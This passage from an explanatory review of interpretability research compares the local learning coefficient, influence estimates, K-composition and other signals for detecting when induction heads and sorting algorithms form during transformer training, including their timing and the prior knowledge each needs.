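where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences between the two solutions in the average loss on each token. If the new solution lowers the loss on both tokens by 2 nats, this term is 0.04 when the learner is 99 per cent in one solution, 0.36 at 90 per cent and 1.0 when the probability is evenly split. The term is largest for the tokens on which the two solutions differ most. In principle, then, influence could help with the problem that the LLC leaves open, since a peak would identify the kind of token that a transition affects.

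Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on a small linear network that learns a hierarchy of categories. The curves of estimated influence matched those from retraining the network without one example. Removing an example only while its influence peaked did more damage than removing it at other times.

They then studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The average influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change at about step 128, strengthened for the next 30,000 steps, and then declined. They note that this matches earlier work on when the induction circuit forms in these models. In a small language model trained from scratch, the influence of induction tokens rose sharply while the model was learning the circuit, so this probe changes along with the circuit, not before it. The probe also required more prior knowledge than the LLC, because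 the researchers had to sort tokens into classes, including induction patterns, before averaging.

In their last experiment, Lee and colleagues gave more weight to induction patterns at different times in training. Induction heads formed much faster when the extra weight came just as the circuit was beginning to form than when it came earlier. Unlike the LLC curves, this is causal evidence, but only that the timing of the data matters, because the experiment did not manipulate degeneracy.

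### Transformers whose algorithm is known

List sorting offers a check that doesn't depend on the induction circuit. Researchers trained small one-layer attention-only transformers to sort ten numbers in ascending order, a task for which others had already worked out the model's algorithm. A one-head model reached perfect accuracy at about step 100. Around step 1,000, its estimated LLC fell while its accuracy stayed the same, and the pattern of tokens that the head copied became more regular. In a two-head model, the LLC began to fall at about the same time as the heads divided the numbers between them, each copying only certain ranges.

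These results support the claim that the LLC can reveal changes in the model while its performance is flat. However, the heads could also change while the LLC was flat. In the two-head model, the attention patterns became sharper long after the LLC had stabilised. When the researchers added noise to the training data, the two heads settled into opposing roles without any drop in the LLC. The size of a drop was also not proportional to how far the heads had specialised, but a drop was still a useful reason to inspect them.

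### Before, with or after the head scores

The next table compares the methods by what a researcher must know beforehand and by their timing relative to the rise in the induction heads' prefix-matching scores.

| Method | Prior knowledge | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | none | bump at about the same time |
| LLC of the whole network | none about the circuit | starts to fall about 2,000 steps earlier, in runs that have a dip |
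| K-composition score | which heads to compare | begins to rise near the start of LM2, over 7,000 steps before LM4 |
| Hessian trace and largest eigenvalue | none | no whole-network comparison in Hoogland and colleagues' study |
| Principal components of token losses | none | turn at about the same time |
| Influence between induction tokens | which tokens continue a repetition | rises as the circuit forms |

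The LLC's 2,000-step lead is less useful than it looks, because a peak is recognisable only after the curve has started to fall, and the smoothing procedure uses estimates from later checkpoints to locate it. The previous-token score also starts to rise in LM3, so tracking attention gives an equally early sign. K-composition has a much longer lead, but the future induction heads at first compose with first-layer heads in general. They keep their high scores with the previous-token heads, while their scores with the other first-layer heads drop later. An observer at the start of LM2 would therefore not have known which pairs of heads to watch.

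Much of the evidence for the LLC comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Jesse Hoogland co-authored the studies by Wang, Baker and Lee and their colleagues. Daniel Murfet, who had the original idea of dividing training into stages by degeneracy, co-authored the papers that introduced the estimator and tested it on autoencoders. Shared methods make their results easier to compare, but a fault in the sampler would affect many of them at once. Lakkapragada's mixed results on the timing of transitions, and the criticism of the localising term in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, therefore deserve more weight than their number suggests.
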